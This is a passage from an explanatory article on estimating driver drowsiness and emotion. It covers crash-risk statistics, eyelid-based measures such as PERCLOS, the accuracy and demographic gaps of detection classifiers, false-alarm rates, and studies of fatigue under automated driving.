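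The 1.57% covers only drowsiness that coders could recognise from a short clip. A more sensitive measure is PERCLOS, the share of time the eyelids cover most of the pupil. In slides from a later talk, *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, Dingus classed drivers as drowsy if their eyes were at least 80% closed for more than 12% of the time. About 6% of baseline driving and about 10% of crashes met this definition, and the odds ratio against model driving was 2.80.

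### From odds ratio to share of crashes

The attributable fraction estimates what share of crashes would not have happened if nobody had driven in a given state. Suppose that driving outside the state carries one unit of risk. The state adds $\mathrm{OR}-1$ units, but only during the share $p$ of driving that people do in it. Dividing the added risk by the total gives

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OR}-1)}{1+p(\mathrm{OR}-1)}.$$

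The table includes distraction as an example of a very common factor. Virginia Tech reports that distracting activities that take drivers' eyes off the road more than double crash risk, and *Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016) reports that distraction in general about doubles it.

| State | Share of ordinary driving | Odds ratio against model driving | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
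| Visible emotion | At most 0.35% | About 10 | At most 3% |
| Drowsiness, from eyelid closure | About 6% | 2.8 | 10% |
| Distracting activity | 52% | About 2 | 34% |

Of the three, visible emotion has by far the highest odds ratio but accounts for the fewest crashes. Eliminating distraction would prevent the most crashes, although a driver is in much more danger while crying than while adjusting the radio.

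The figure for drowsiness is too high, however. Drivers were drowsy in about 10% of crashes, so an attributable fraction of 10% would mean that almost none of those crashes would have happened had the driver been alert. But an odds ratio of 2.8 implies that about 36% of them would have happened anyway, since $1/2.8\approx0.36$.

The contradiction arises because the formula needs an odds ratio comparing drowsy drivers with all other drivers, but 2.8 compares them only with model drivers. If 10% of crashes and 6% of baselines involve drowsiness, the odds ratio against all other drivers is about 1.7, and the attributable fraction falls to about 4%. The fractions for emotion and distraction are probably too high for the same reason.

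The comparison between drowsiness and emotion is also uneven, because the eyelid measure picks up drivers who look only slightly sleepy, whereas coders counted emotion only when they could see it. An equally sensitive measure of anger would find more of it, probably with a lower odds ratio, and anger's estimated share of crashes could go up or down.

### What the emotion estimate can support

The estimate for emotion rests on few crashes. Coders found only 58 crashes with any kind of impairment in the later database, and drivers showed visible emotion in some of those. If emotion was present in 12 crashes and 50 baselines, for example, a tenfold odds ratio would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19. At an odds ratio of 5, emotion would still be dangerous, but its attributable fraction would be less than half as large as at 10.

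Coders also had to infer emotion from faces and behaviour, so they would have counted a furious driver with a blank expression as unemotional. The tenfold figure therefore describes drivers who felt strongly enough, or were expressive enough, for a stranger to notice their emotion on video. It is weak evidence about the risk from mild irritation. Coders might also have looked harder for signs of emotion in clips that ended in a crash.

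Dingus's group put anger, sadness, crying and agitation into one category, although the experiments in the previous section suggest that anger and sadness affect driving differently. Young showed that this kind of pooling can be misleading when he re-analysed the same study's results for speeding, which Dingus's group had given an odds ratio of 12.8. He separated drivers who exceeded the speed limit from those who stayed within it but drove too fast for the conditions, and removed clips that also showed other errors, impairments or distractions. The odds ratio was then 5.4 for exceeding the limit and 71.5 for driving within it but too fast for the conditions.

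Working out what caused what is even harder. Suppose the nurse had crashed half a minute after the lorry swung out. A coder would have seen an angry driver and then a crash, but the lorry driver's behaviour could have caused both the anger and the crash. Heavy or aggressive traffic makes people angry and also endangers drivers who stay calm.

Researchers could try to correct for this by comparing angry and calm drivers in similar traffic. If they also compared only drivers at the same speed, though, they would miss any harm that anger does by making people speed. In *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk*, a survey of 1,974 Chinese drivers, anger was linked to crash risk only through violations and errors. But the survey relied on drivers' own reports of how easily they got angry, and counted traffic tickets and lost concentration as part of crash risk, so it can't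 establish that anger came first.

The evidence that sleepiness causes crashes is stronger, because experimenters have kept people awake and found that they drove worse on a track. The size of the effect on real roads is less certain. People are sleepier at night, when darkness and drunk drivers also make the roads more dangerous. Young points out that neither analysis matched crashes with baselines from the same time of day.

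The volunteers may not have been typical drivers either. The researchers first phoned people at random from a pool of 17,000 who had already volunteered, then opened recruitment to other willing drivers because too few agreed, according to *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022). They also deliberately over-recruited young and old drivers. People who often drive drowsy may have been less willing to have a camera pointed at their faces.

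### Why official counts of drowsy crashes are so low

In their reports, police attributed 633 deaths in the United States in 2023 to crashes involving a drowsy driver. Macek puts the number at 6,326, ten times as many, by applying a statistical estimate for 2017–2021 to the 2023 death toll.

Police nearly always arrive after the evidence of drowsiness has gone. The impact wakes a sleepy driver, police have no equivalent of a breathalyser for sleepiness, and a driver who admits to nodding off may get into trouble. If a driver who was alone in the car dies, nobody can say whether she was awake. Many police forms also don't separate "not drowsy" from "unknown".

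The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* (2018) avoided these problems by using video from the naturalistic study. Coders examined drivers' eyelids frame by frame in the one to three minutes before each of 701 crashes. Using three minutes of video, they classed 19% of drivers who crashed in the dark and 6% of those who crashed in daylight as drowsy. More than half the drivers who crashed were under 25, compared with 23% nationally, but the share who were drowsy did not differ significantly by age.

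None of the 905 crashes was fatal, so the video data could not be used to produce an estimate for deaths. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) instead used investigations of crashes in which at least one car was towed away. Specialist investigators interviewed drivers and examined medical records. They recorded 3.1% of 20,292 drivers as drowsy but could not determine the state of another 41.4%.

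The foundation built a model to fill in the missing answers by estimating how likely each driver was to have been drowsy, based on details such as the time of day, the speed limit, the type of crash and whether the driver had been drinking. It then applied the model to every American driver of a car, van or pickup in a fatal crash.

| Source | Crashes of all or lesser severity | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
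| Police reports | 1.4% of police-reported crashes (2011–2015) | 1.5% (2023) |
| Video of eyelids | 8.8–9.5% of all crashes filmed; 10.6–10.8% of those serious enough to report | None filmed |
| Investigations and model | 5.9% of tow-away crashes (2017–2021) | 17.6% (2017–2021) |

The video estimate for all crashes is higher than the investigators' estimate partly because the definitions of drowsiness differ. Investigators recorded drowsiness only if the driver had been sleeping or dozing, while a driver could meet the video estimate's eyelid definition without falling asleep. The investigators' definition therefore leaves out many drivers who drove worse because they had slept too little.

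The 17.6% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9% to 23.4%, so even the lower end is several times the police figure. The researchers also tested the model by hiding 40% of the known answers and having it estimate them. Across 100 attempts, the estimated share of drowsy drivers differed from the true share by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

That test is easier than the real task because the researchers hid answers at random, whereas the answers that were actually missing were concentrated among drivers who died. Investigators could not determine the state of 83% of these drivers, compared with 40% of survivors. The model relies on the assumption that the same clues point to drowsiness in both groups. It would also reproduce the investigators' habits, such as any tendency to suspect sleep more readily after a crash at five in the morning.

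Earlier studies found similar figures for fatal crashes, about 15% to 21%, but most inferred drowsiness from the circumstances of the crash in much the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than a matching result from video would be. NHTSA cites a range of 2% to 20% of traffic deaths. The low end is close to the police count, which the agency accepts is too low. A figure in the teens seems the most reasonable estimate for now.

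The model estimates that the share of drowsy drivers in fatal crashes is highest between 3:00 and 6:59 a.m., when the nurse was driving home. It classed as drowsy 45% of the drivers who crossed the centre line and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. Macek cites a survey of 2,205 nurses in which 30% had dozed off at the wheel while commuting.

The 6,326 deaths are the model's estimate of how many people died in crashes that involved a drowsy driver, although Macek describes them as "caused by drowsy driving". Some of those drivers would have crashed anyway, and about a third had been drinking. Even if alcohol were entirely to blame whenever it was present, drowsy-driving crashes would account for about 11% of all traffic deaths between 2017 and 2021.

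## Estimating a driver's state inside a moving car

An in-car system has to estimate from sensor data whether a driver is sleepy while she is still driving, whereas crash investigators can interview her and read her medical records. The process runs from sensor to signal, features, time window, classifier and output, and an error at any stage can affect the final estimate.

### From a video of the face to an estimate

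The camera in the nurse's car is the sensor, and its signal is a video of her face, perhaps at 30 frames a second. Software finds points around her eyes in each frame and turns them into features, which are numbers that describe one aspect of the image. A common feature is the eye aspect ratio, a measure of how open the eye is. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, calculate it from six points:

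$$\mathrm{EAR}=\frac{\lVert p_2-p_6\rVert+\lVert p_3-p_5\rVert}{2\,\lVert p_1-p_4\rVert}.$$

$p_1$ and $p_4$ are the corners of the eye, and the other two pairs are opposite points on the upper and lower lids. If the eye is 30 pixels wide and the lids are 9 pixels apart at both pairs, the ratio is 0.30. If the lids droop until they are 5 pixels apart, the ratio falls to 0.17. Ajayi and colleagues count an eye as closed below 0.21. A driver whose lids are only 6 pixels apart when she is wide awake has a ratio of 0.20, so this fixed threshold would always class her eyes as closed.

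Everybody blinks, so the system summarises many frames over a time window instead of relying on one. If the nurse's eyes are mostly closed for 7.2 seconds in a minute, her PERCLOS is 12%, the cut-off that Dingus used for his road videos. A two-second microsleep adds only about 3 percentage points. A system that relied on one-minute PERCLOS could therefore miss the most dangerous two seconds of the drive, unless it had a separate alarm for any long closure. Shorter windows react faster but are less accurate.

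The classifier then combines the features into an output, such as "drowsy" or a probability. It may be a simple threshold or a rule learned by computer from recordings of alert and drowsy people.

### What PERCLOS can and can't pick up

PERCLOS owes much of its reputation to a 1998 study in which ten people stayed awake for 42 hours and took the psychomotor vigilance test. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reports that PERCLOS tracked their lapses better than blinks or EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. PERCLOS can also reveal lapses during listening tasks, so it reflects a loss of alertness as well as the inability to see with closed eyes.

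Researchers calculate PERCLOS, the percentage of time a driver's eyes are closed, in different ways. Most count an eye as closed when the lid covers more than 80% of the opening, but some have used 70% or 75%. Some exclude blinks shorter than a set limit, which may be 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds. Suppose a driver blinks 20 times a minute and each blink covers her pupil for 150 milliseconds. Those blinks add 5% to her PERCLOS if the system counts them and nothing if it doesn't, so a 12% cut-off is easier to reach in a system that counts them.

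Measurements of eye closure also depend on the device. In one experiment that Abe reviews, two devices monitored the same 22 people after a normal night and after a sleepless one. One device recorded more eye closure after the sleepless night. The other recorded no change, possibly because it took only three readings a second.

PERCLOS is most useful when a driver is close to falling asleep. It did not change in a simulator study of people who had lost two or four hours' sleep, even though losing four hours can impair driving. It also did not change in Cai and colleagues' study of older drivers, even though the drivers crossed lane markings more often. Other measures have often done better in driving studies. In one study, blink duration best predicted which simulator drives would end in a crash. In another, an algorithm that used steering detected lane departures caused by drowsiness better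 than PERCLOS did. But Abe finds no alternative that is consistently better.

### Other signals and what defeats them

Each of the main signals has its own weaknesses.

| Signal | Usual change with sleepiness | Time needed for an estimate | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyelids | Slower, longer closures | A second or two for one long closure, about a minute for PERCLOS | Glare, glasses, head movement |
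| Gaze | More scattered on a track, narrower in a laboratory | About a minute | Traffic and road layout, which also move the eyes |
| Steering and lane position | Later, larger corrections and more weaving | A minute or more | Bends, wind, automated steering |
| Heart | Often a slower pulse, with more variation between beats | Several minutes for the variation | Body movement, changes in breathing, stress |
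| Skin conductance | Lower | Seconds, with a lag | People whose skin barely responds |
| EEG | More alpha activity | Seconds | Poor contact with the scalp, differences between people |

El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani (2026), in *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection*, conclude that bodily signals such as EEG give earlier and more direct signs of drowsiness than cameras do. But most of these signals require a sensor touching the driver. Few people would wear electrodes for everyday driving, though engineers have built heart sensors into steering wheels and breathing sensors into seat belts. Breathing sensors are especially prone to noise from movement.

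Reviewers also disagree about what some bodily signals show. Lohani and colleagues report that heart rate falls with drowsiness, while El Sahmarany and colleagues say that it doesn't change much and that skin conductance and EEG are more useful.

Most modern cars can measure steering without an extra sensor, even in the dark. But steering data can reveal a problem only after the driver has begun to steer badly, and a phone conversation may hide her sleepiness by steadying her lane position. When lane centring is on, the data reveal almost nothing about the driver because the system is doing the steering.

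The earliest warning could come before the drive begins. Abe describes a study that followed night-shift workers' ordinary driving for two weeks. Blink duration and PERCLOS, measured before they set off, best predicted whether they would have microsleeps at the wheel. A car that took these measurements before departure could suggest a nap while the driver is still safely parked.

### No agreed measure of sleepiness

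A classifier usually learns from recordings labelled alert or drowsy, so errors in the labels limit its accuracy. *Electroencephalogram-Based Approaches for Driver Drowsiness Detection and Management* lists at least 22 reference standards from earlier studies. The review describes self-assessment as unreliable and favours PERCLOS. But if developers train a camera system to reproduce PERCLOS, a high score shows only that the system measures eyelid closure well. It would also share PERCLOS's weakness with moderately sleepy drivers.

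Self-ratings avoid this circularity, but researchers can't ask for them often. *Prediction of drowsiness using EEG signals in young Indonesian drivers* collected them every 15 minutes because more frequent questions would affect people's alertness. With video at 30 frames a second, one rating would label 27,000 frames, including any from before the driver became sleepy. The labels also depend on the cut-off. A driver who rates herself a 7 counts as sleepy in *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, but falls into a middle category in some other studies.

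Observers can label a video without interrupting the driver. Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, had three experienced raters score the faces of 17 people driving a simulator, in five-second segments. They compared the scores with other measures from the same five-minute stretches of driving. Converted to ordinary correlations, the average results within each person were:

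| | Self-rating (KSS) | Observers | Lane-position variability | PERCLOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | 0.76 | | | |
| Lane-position variability | 0.61 | 0.86 | | |
| PERCLOS | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 | |
| EEG alpha activity | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Observers did well here, partly because they and PERCLOS both relied on the eyelids. Self-ratings and PERCLOS shared only about a quarter of their variation, so a system that matched one perfectly would often disagree with the other. The study probably also overstates how well all the measures work, because Uchiyama and colleagues recruited nobody who wore glasses and analysed only people whose sleepiness ratings covered a wide enough range. It's easier to tell a wide-awake person from one who is fighting sleep than to place someone in between.

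Observers did much worse with video from a real motorway. Ahlstrom, Fors and colleagues showed 54 one-minute clips to 40 volunteers and asked them to rate each driver's sleepiness on a three-level scale (*Video-based observer rated sleepiness versus self-reported subjective sleepiness in real road driving*, 2015). Their ratings matched the drivers' own in 41% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The volunteers barely agreed with one another, and they rated drivers as sleepier at night even after the analysis adjusted for the drivers' own ratings. Their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had matched the driver's rating.

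These volunteers had little training and the video was poor, so the result doesn't show that expert raters would fail on the road. It is still a reason for caution about crash studies in which coders judge drowsiness from a short clip.

Drivers can overestimate or underestimate their own drowsiness. In *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026), a Virginia Tech study of 61 normally rested people on real roads, drivers tended to rate themselves as drowsier than researchers rated them. When the study used other measures as the reference, drivers' ratings identified 64% to 74% of the drowsy periods but wrongly flagged 22% to 32% of the alert ones. Lohani and colleagues describe the opposite error in an earlier experiment, where people reported feeling more vigilant at the end of a three-hour drive even though their heart rate and brain activity suggested they were less vigilant.

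If a fifth of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a perfect detector will score 80%. A worse detector that reproduces the labellers' mistakes could score higher. The Virginia Tech study found that combining several measures helps, because a wrong label from one measure is then less likely to decide the result.

*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) compared several datasets and found that the bodily signs of drowsiness differed with its cause. A system trained only on sleep-deprived people may therefore fail on someone made drowsy by boredom. One public dataset, which *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning* uses for training, contains 14 people with an average age of about 23. They had been awake for more than a day and were taking reaction tests, not driving.

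### Accuracy on strangers

Many published systems are more than 90% accurate, but often because researchers tested them on people who were also in the training data. If researchers split video frames at random, nearly identical frames from the same second can end up in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well by learning what a particular person looked like in the drowsy recording. Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025), in *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, suspect that some earlier studies of vehicle movement had similar data leaks. When they compared several methods under the same conditions on a public dataset, the best was 88% accurate.

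Researchers can check whether a model works on new drivers by testing it on people whose data was left out of training. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) does this for brain recordings, and also reports a test on people who were in the training data. Ajayi and colleagues did it for eyelids, using 65,929 images of four drivers. They trained classifiers on three drivers at a time and tested them on the fourth.

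Their most accurate classifier was right 57.6% of the time. They studied another one most closely because it was better at identifying drowsy drivers. It was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for always answering "drowsy", and it did worse than that baseline for two of the four drivers. For a third driver, it identified 94% of the drowsy sequences, but more than half of its "drowsy" answers were wrong.

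By contrast, another team reported 96.2% on the same collection of videos without keeping the training and test drivers separate. The gap also reflects different inputs, since the other team's model used video of the whole face and head, while Ajayi and colleagues used eyelid measurements from at most one second. A second is too short to calculate a useful PERCLOS, and four drivers are too few to settle how well eyelid systems work on drivers they weren't trained on. But the result shows that a score above 90% guarantees little when the test doesn't separate drivers.

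Heart and skin signals vary between people too. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) had four men wear a wristband in a Level 2 car on public highways. A classifier sorted their signals into four levels of awareness. It was right 92.7% of the time when trained only on data from the same man, and 54% of the time when trained on data from several.

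The first figure is probably too high, which weakens the apparently strong case for personal models. Each sample covered 30 seconds and a new one began every 3 seconds, so neighbouring samples shared 90% of their data. The researchers then assigned samples to training and testing at random, so a test sample could share most of its data with a training sample. A fairer test would train the classifier on one day's drive and test it on another day's.

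### What personalisation adds

A less ambitious approach is to adjust a general method to each driver's normal values. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026), calibrating the eye and mouth thresholds for each driver before the drive improved accuracy by 2–3% over fixed thresholds. The same system classified the state of the eyes with 99.1% accuracy, but that is a much easier task than detecting drowsiness.

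If the car calibrates just before the nurse drives at half past five in the morning, it may record her already drooping eyelids as normal. It would do better to store her values from drives when she was well rested, as long as it could tell who was driving. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead proposes a system that adapts to a new driver during use. This avoids a calibration session, but a system that keeps adapting needs a way to avoid treating gradually increasing sleepiness as the driver's new normal.

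Personalisation is more likely to work with PERCLOS than with many other measures, because each person's eyelids respond consistently to sleep loss. Abe reports that when 12 people stayed awake for 26 hours on two occasions, PERCLOS was more repeatable within each person than heart rate, EEG or self-ratings. But a personal threshold won't help if a driver's eyelids hardly respond to sleepiness, and the car would then need another measure.

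### Which drivers the systems fail

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from the European research project ALFIE, reports a 2026 audit of six drowsiness classifiers, five publicly available. The auditors tested each classifier on about 2,000 images, half showing drowsy drivers, first with the full camera frame and then with only the face. Annotators had labelled the drivers' apparent ethnicity and gender, and whether they had glasses or facial hair.

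The auditors scored the classifiers from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of drowsy drivers that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In every test, scores for the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points. Scores were most often lowest for African and Middle Eastern drivers. Glasses significantly reduced performance in 9 of the 12 tests. One classifier missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, a gap that was not apparent from its overall accuracy.

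The classifiers did significantly better on bearded drivers in 9 of the 12 tests. A beard can't make sleepiness easier to see, so the classifiers had probably learned some accidental pattern in their training images. The audit also found that the two classifiers with the smallest gaps between groups were close to guessing. A small gap doesn't show that a classifier works, because one that labeled every driver "alert" would treat all groups equally but miss every drowsy driver.

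The audit used still images and mostly public models, so its figures can't be applied directly to the cameras in cars on sale. Carmakers can use video, infrared light and much larger collections of faces, but only tests of their systems can show whether the gaps are smaller.

In an earlier study, *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019), models trained on two public datasets were right only 50% of the time on a more representative set of drivers, no better than guessing. The study attributes this to unrepresentative training data, which left the models poor at generalising to darker skin. But Ajayi and colleagues used one of the same datasets and got results close to guessing on new drivers from within it, so those models may fail on drivers they weren't trained on, whatever their skin colour. The 2019 study's better evidence of unequal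 accuracy comes from a third dataset, whose models did well overall but failed systematically on particular groups.

Studies of drowsiness detection often leave out the people whom detection systems are most likely to misjudge. The survey *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) found that only 47% of studies that monitored drivers' faces or behaviour reported including people with glasses, although 37% of Australians wear prescription glasses full-time. Most studies used people of only one ethnicity or didn't report ethnicity. More varied images would help systems handle glasses and different skin colours, but wouldn't help them detect when older drivers become dangerous without closing their eyes, because the eyelids don't provide the necessary information.

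### Stress and emotion

Estimating stress is a separate problem, and sensor measurements are less directly linked to what the driver feels. In *Estimating Markers of Driving Stress through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring*, Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 31 people in a simulator. Some events were meant to make drivers impatient, such as a delivery van that kept stopping. Others were meant to surprise them, such as an exploding barrel, or to irritate them, such as a car that swerved and braked in front of them. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these stretches from free driving and always tested it on people who were not in the training data.

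Given one moment from each kind of driving, the classifier scored the stressful one higher 81% of the time. It did so 76% of the time with skin conductance alone and 70% with heart signals alone. These are respectable results for drivers the classifier had not been trained on, and well above the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are weaker evidence that a car could recognise stress on the road. Free driving came first, and its opening minute also served as each person's baseline, so later stretches might have looked different just because time had passed. Each estimate also used data from the 15 seconds after the moment being estimated, so a car using the same method would be at least 15 seconds late. Avramidis and colleagues left out heart-rate variability because it takes several minutes to measure reliably. The nurse's anger at the lorry might have largely faded by then.

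The classifier also learned to detect events, whether or not they upset the driver. It was not trained to distinguish impatience from surprise or irritation, and skin conductance and heart rate indicate arousal but not its cause. A car could use other information to narrow down the cause. A racing pulse just after hard braking is probably related to the braking, but the driver could still be either frightened or angry.

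*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, concluded that faces don't reliably show which emotion a person is feeling, which limits what a camera can detect about a driver. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A system trained on photographs of scowling actors could mistake a driver squinting into low sun for an angry one.

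Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the debate had focused too narrowly on six emotions and their supposed standard expressions. They argued that people can distinguish dozens of emotions from the face, body and voice, so the failure of the six-emotion model doesn't mean expressions are uninformative. A car with a microphone might therefore judge a driver's emotions better than one with only a camera.

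The reply is a good reason to build richer models of expression, but it doesn't show that a car could infer what a driver feels. Observers can agree that a face looks angry when the person isn't. The nurse is also alone in her car, so she may show very little of her anger. To check a system properly, researchers would need to know what drivers felt at particular moments. They can use sleep records, reaction tests and eyelid measurements together to check for sleepiness, but they have no comparable set of measures for emotion. Facial expression is at best a weak clue to a driver's emotion, which a car could combine with information about what has just happened on the road.

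### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the state it detects is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of drowsy drivers (its sensitivity) and correctly classifies 95% of alert ones (its specificity). If drowsiness is present in 1.5% of checks, close to the share that coders found in ordinary driving, then 100,000 checks include 1,500 of drowsy drivers. The detector flags 1,350 of these, along with 5% of the other 98,500, which adds 4,925 false alarms. About 21.5% of the 6,275 alarms are correct.

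In general, if $p$ is the share of checks in which the driver is drowsy, $s$ is the sensitivity and $c$ is the specificity, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

The same detector does much better where drowsiness is more common. The second row of the table uses the 6% that Dingus found from eyelid closure, and the third uses an invented figure for nurses driving home after a night shift.

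| Share of checks with a drowsy driver | Correct alarms per 100,000 checks | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,350 | 4,925 | 21.5% |
| 6% | 5,400 | 4,700 | 53.5% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 88.5% |

An alarm at dawn is therefore more likely to be correct than the same alarm at ten in the morning. A car already tracks the time and the length of the current drive, so it needs no new equipment to use them. For the first row, raising specificity from 95% to 99% would also greatly increase the share of correct alarms, to about 58%.

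A car checks repeatedly, which makes false alarms more noticeable. With one check a minute, a specificity of 95% gives an alert driver an average of three false alarms an hour. If errors were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% for any pair of checks, but it would also lower the chance of catching a drowsy driver from 90% on a single check to 81% on a pair. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a cause such as glare on a driver's glasses will probably still be there a minute later. Some alert drivers would then get repeated false alarms while others got none.

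NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, applies similar reasoning to alcohol. It explains why the agency hasn't yet issued the rule that US law requires for technology that stops or limits a car when its driver is impaired. The agency cites an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and says that even technology with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly restrict a driver or fail to restrict an impaired one in "millions to tens of millions" of cases a year.

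NHTSA's range understates the problem, on the plainest reading of its own figures. If each trip involves one decision and 0.1% of decisions are wrong, there are 227 million errors a year. Accuracy of 99.99% would still leave about 23 million, and 99.999% would leave more than 2 million.

The errors would also fall mainly on sober drivers. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode were one trip, and the technology were 99.9% accurate for both sober and impaired drivers, it would correctly flag almost all of these trips and wrongly flag about 227 million trips by sober drivers. Only about 36% of the flagged trips would involve an impaired driver.

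These figures don't apply directly to drowsiness. By the estimates above, drowsy driving is more common than drunk driving, so a larger share of alarms would be correct, and a mistaken chime does far less harm than a car that won't start. But an alcohol system can make its main check before the car moves, and developers can compare its result with a blood test. For drowsiness, they would first have to agree on what counts as a correct result. Even with these advantages, no alcohol technology that NHTSA knows of is claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

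## What automation does to the driver's state, and what that state does to a takeover

Automated steering can make a driver sleepier. Suppose the nurse switches on lane centring and adaptive cruise control as soon as she joins the motorway. With even less to do, she becomes less aroused, and her next task may be the hardest of the drive. At Level 2, she must spot a lorry swinging out and brake even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3, she could be reading when the car signals her to take over.

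### Why too little work might do harm

According to the passive-fatigue account, a driver with little to do gradually loses interest in the task, and her alertness declines the longer the monotony lasts. The first few minutes should do little harm, and a more engaging task should help quickly.

In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a different mechanism, malleable attentional resources theory. They argued that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the task. Older theories assumed that this capacity is fixed, so a driver with an easy task has plenty to spare.

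Suppose a driver can normally give 100 units of attention, and supervising the car takes 20. If her capacity is fixed, she can cope with an emergency that needs 90. If it has shrunk to 40 to match the easy task, the same emergency needs more than twice what she has, at least until her attention expands again. (The numbers are invented.)

Young and Stanton used a simulator to test whether drivers' attentional capacity shrinks as the car does more of the driving. Drivers also did a visual side task when they had attention to spare, and the researchers divided the number of correct answers by the time spent looking at the task. If capacity were fixed, this rate should stay about the same at every level of automation. Drivers gave fewer correct answers per second when the car did more of the driving. This fits shrinking capacity, but drivers may also have worked more slowly because they had no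 pressing need to look back at the road.

Chong and Baldwin's doubts about mental "resources" also apply to this theory. A simpler version could still hold, in which people put in only as much effort as a task seems to need.

The two accounts differ mainly on timing. Shrinking attention should affect even a well-rested driver within minutes, while passive fatigue should take longer. Young and Stanton advise holding automation back until it can do the whole job reliably, which Halin and colleagues describe as the "cliff-edge" principle.

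### Fifty minutes in a simulator and twenty on a highway

In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity, and takeover performance* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026), participants spent 50 minutes in simulated Level 3 driving with nothing else to do. They were significantly more fatigued afterwards than in a baseline period of manual driving. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Participants' heart rates fell and they blinked more often.

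Fatigue was lower when the participants did a memory task while the car drove, which suggests that inactivity was part of the cause. Automation may not account for all of the increase in fatigue, though, because the professional drivers in Ma and colleagues' study also felt more fatigued after an hour of steering for themselves.

Results from real roads are less consistent. *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018) compared manual driving with Tesla's Autopilot on open highways. With Autopilot on, drivers showed less physiological activation and responded more slowly in a detection response task. The sample was 22 people aged 21 to 35, all driving the same make of car.

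The same research group at the University of Utah then ran a larger experiment with a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) and *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) both report on it and seem to disagree. Both describe 71 drivers with the same average age, in the same cars and on the same roads, so they are evidently two analyses of one experiment.

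Each participant drove one to four of the cars on two interstate highways, with and without automation. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes. For all but the first two minutes, drivers also did the detection response task, pressing a switch whenever they felt a vibration.

Strayer and colleagues found that drivers responded slightly more slowly and missed slightly more vibrations with automation on. Either drowsiness or closer attention to the road could cause this. They concluded that drivers were paying slightly more attention to driving, because alpha activity in the brain was lower, which is evidence against drowsiness, and drivers reported more excitement and nervousness. The differences accounted for at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure, and the study found no meaningful difference in arousal or workload.

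Lohani and colleagues found no significant difference in heart rate, heart-rate variability or response time. They averaged each driver's results over the two highways, whereas the earlier design kept the highways separate. This difference in method may be why the slight slowing was significant in only one analysis.

Lohani and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are the same. Each factor was the probability of the data under a model that includes automation, divided by their probability under a model that leaves it out. The factors ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0004, so the data were 2,500 to 5,000 times as probable under the model without automation.

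These values exaggerate how firmly the experiment rules out an average effect. The fuller model also allowed automation's effect to differ by age group and by car, and a Bayes factor penalises a model for each term that proves unnecessary. For the average effect alone, a common rough approximation is

$$\mathrm{BF}\approx\frac{e^{F/2}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $F$ is the test statistic for automation and $n$ is the number of observations. There were 192 pairings of a driver with a car, each in two modes, so $n$ is about 384.

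| Measure | $F$ | Published Bayes factor | Rough Bayes factor for the average effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Heart-rate variability | 1.76 | 0.0004 | 0.12 |
| Response time | 2.76 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |

On the scale Lohani and colleagues use, 0.05 is strong evidence of no difference, and 0.12 and 0.20 are moderate evidence. The experiment still makes a large effect on these drives unlikely.

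### Drive length, novelty and road type

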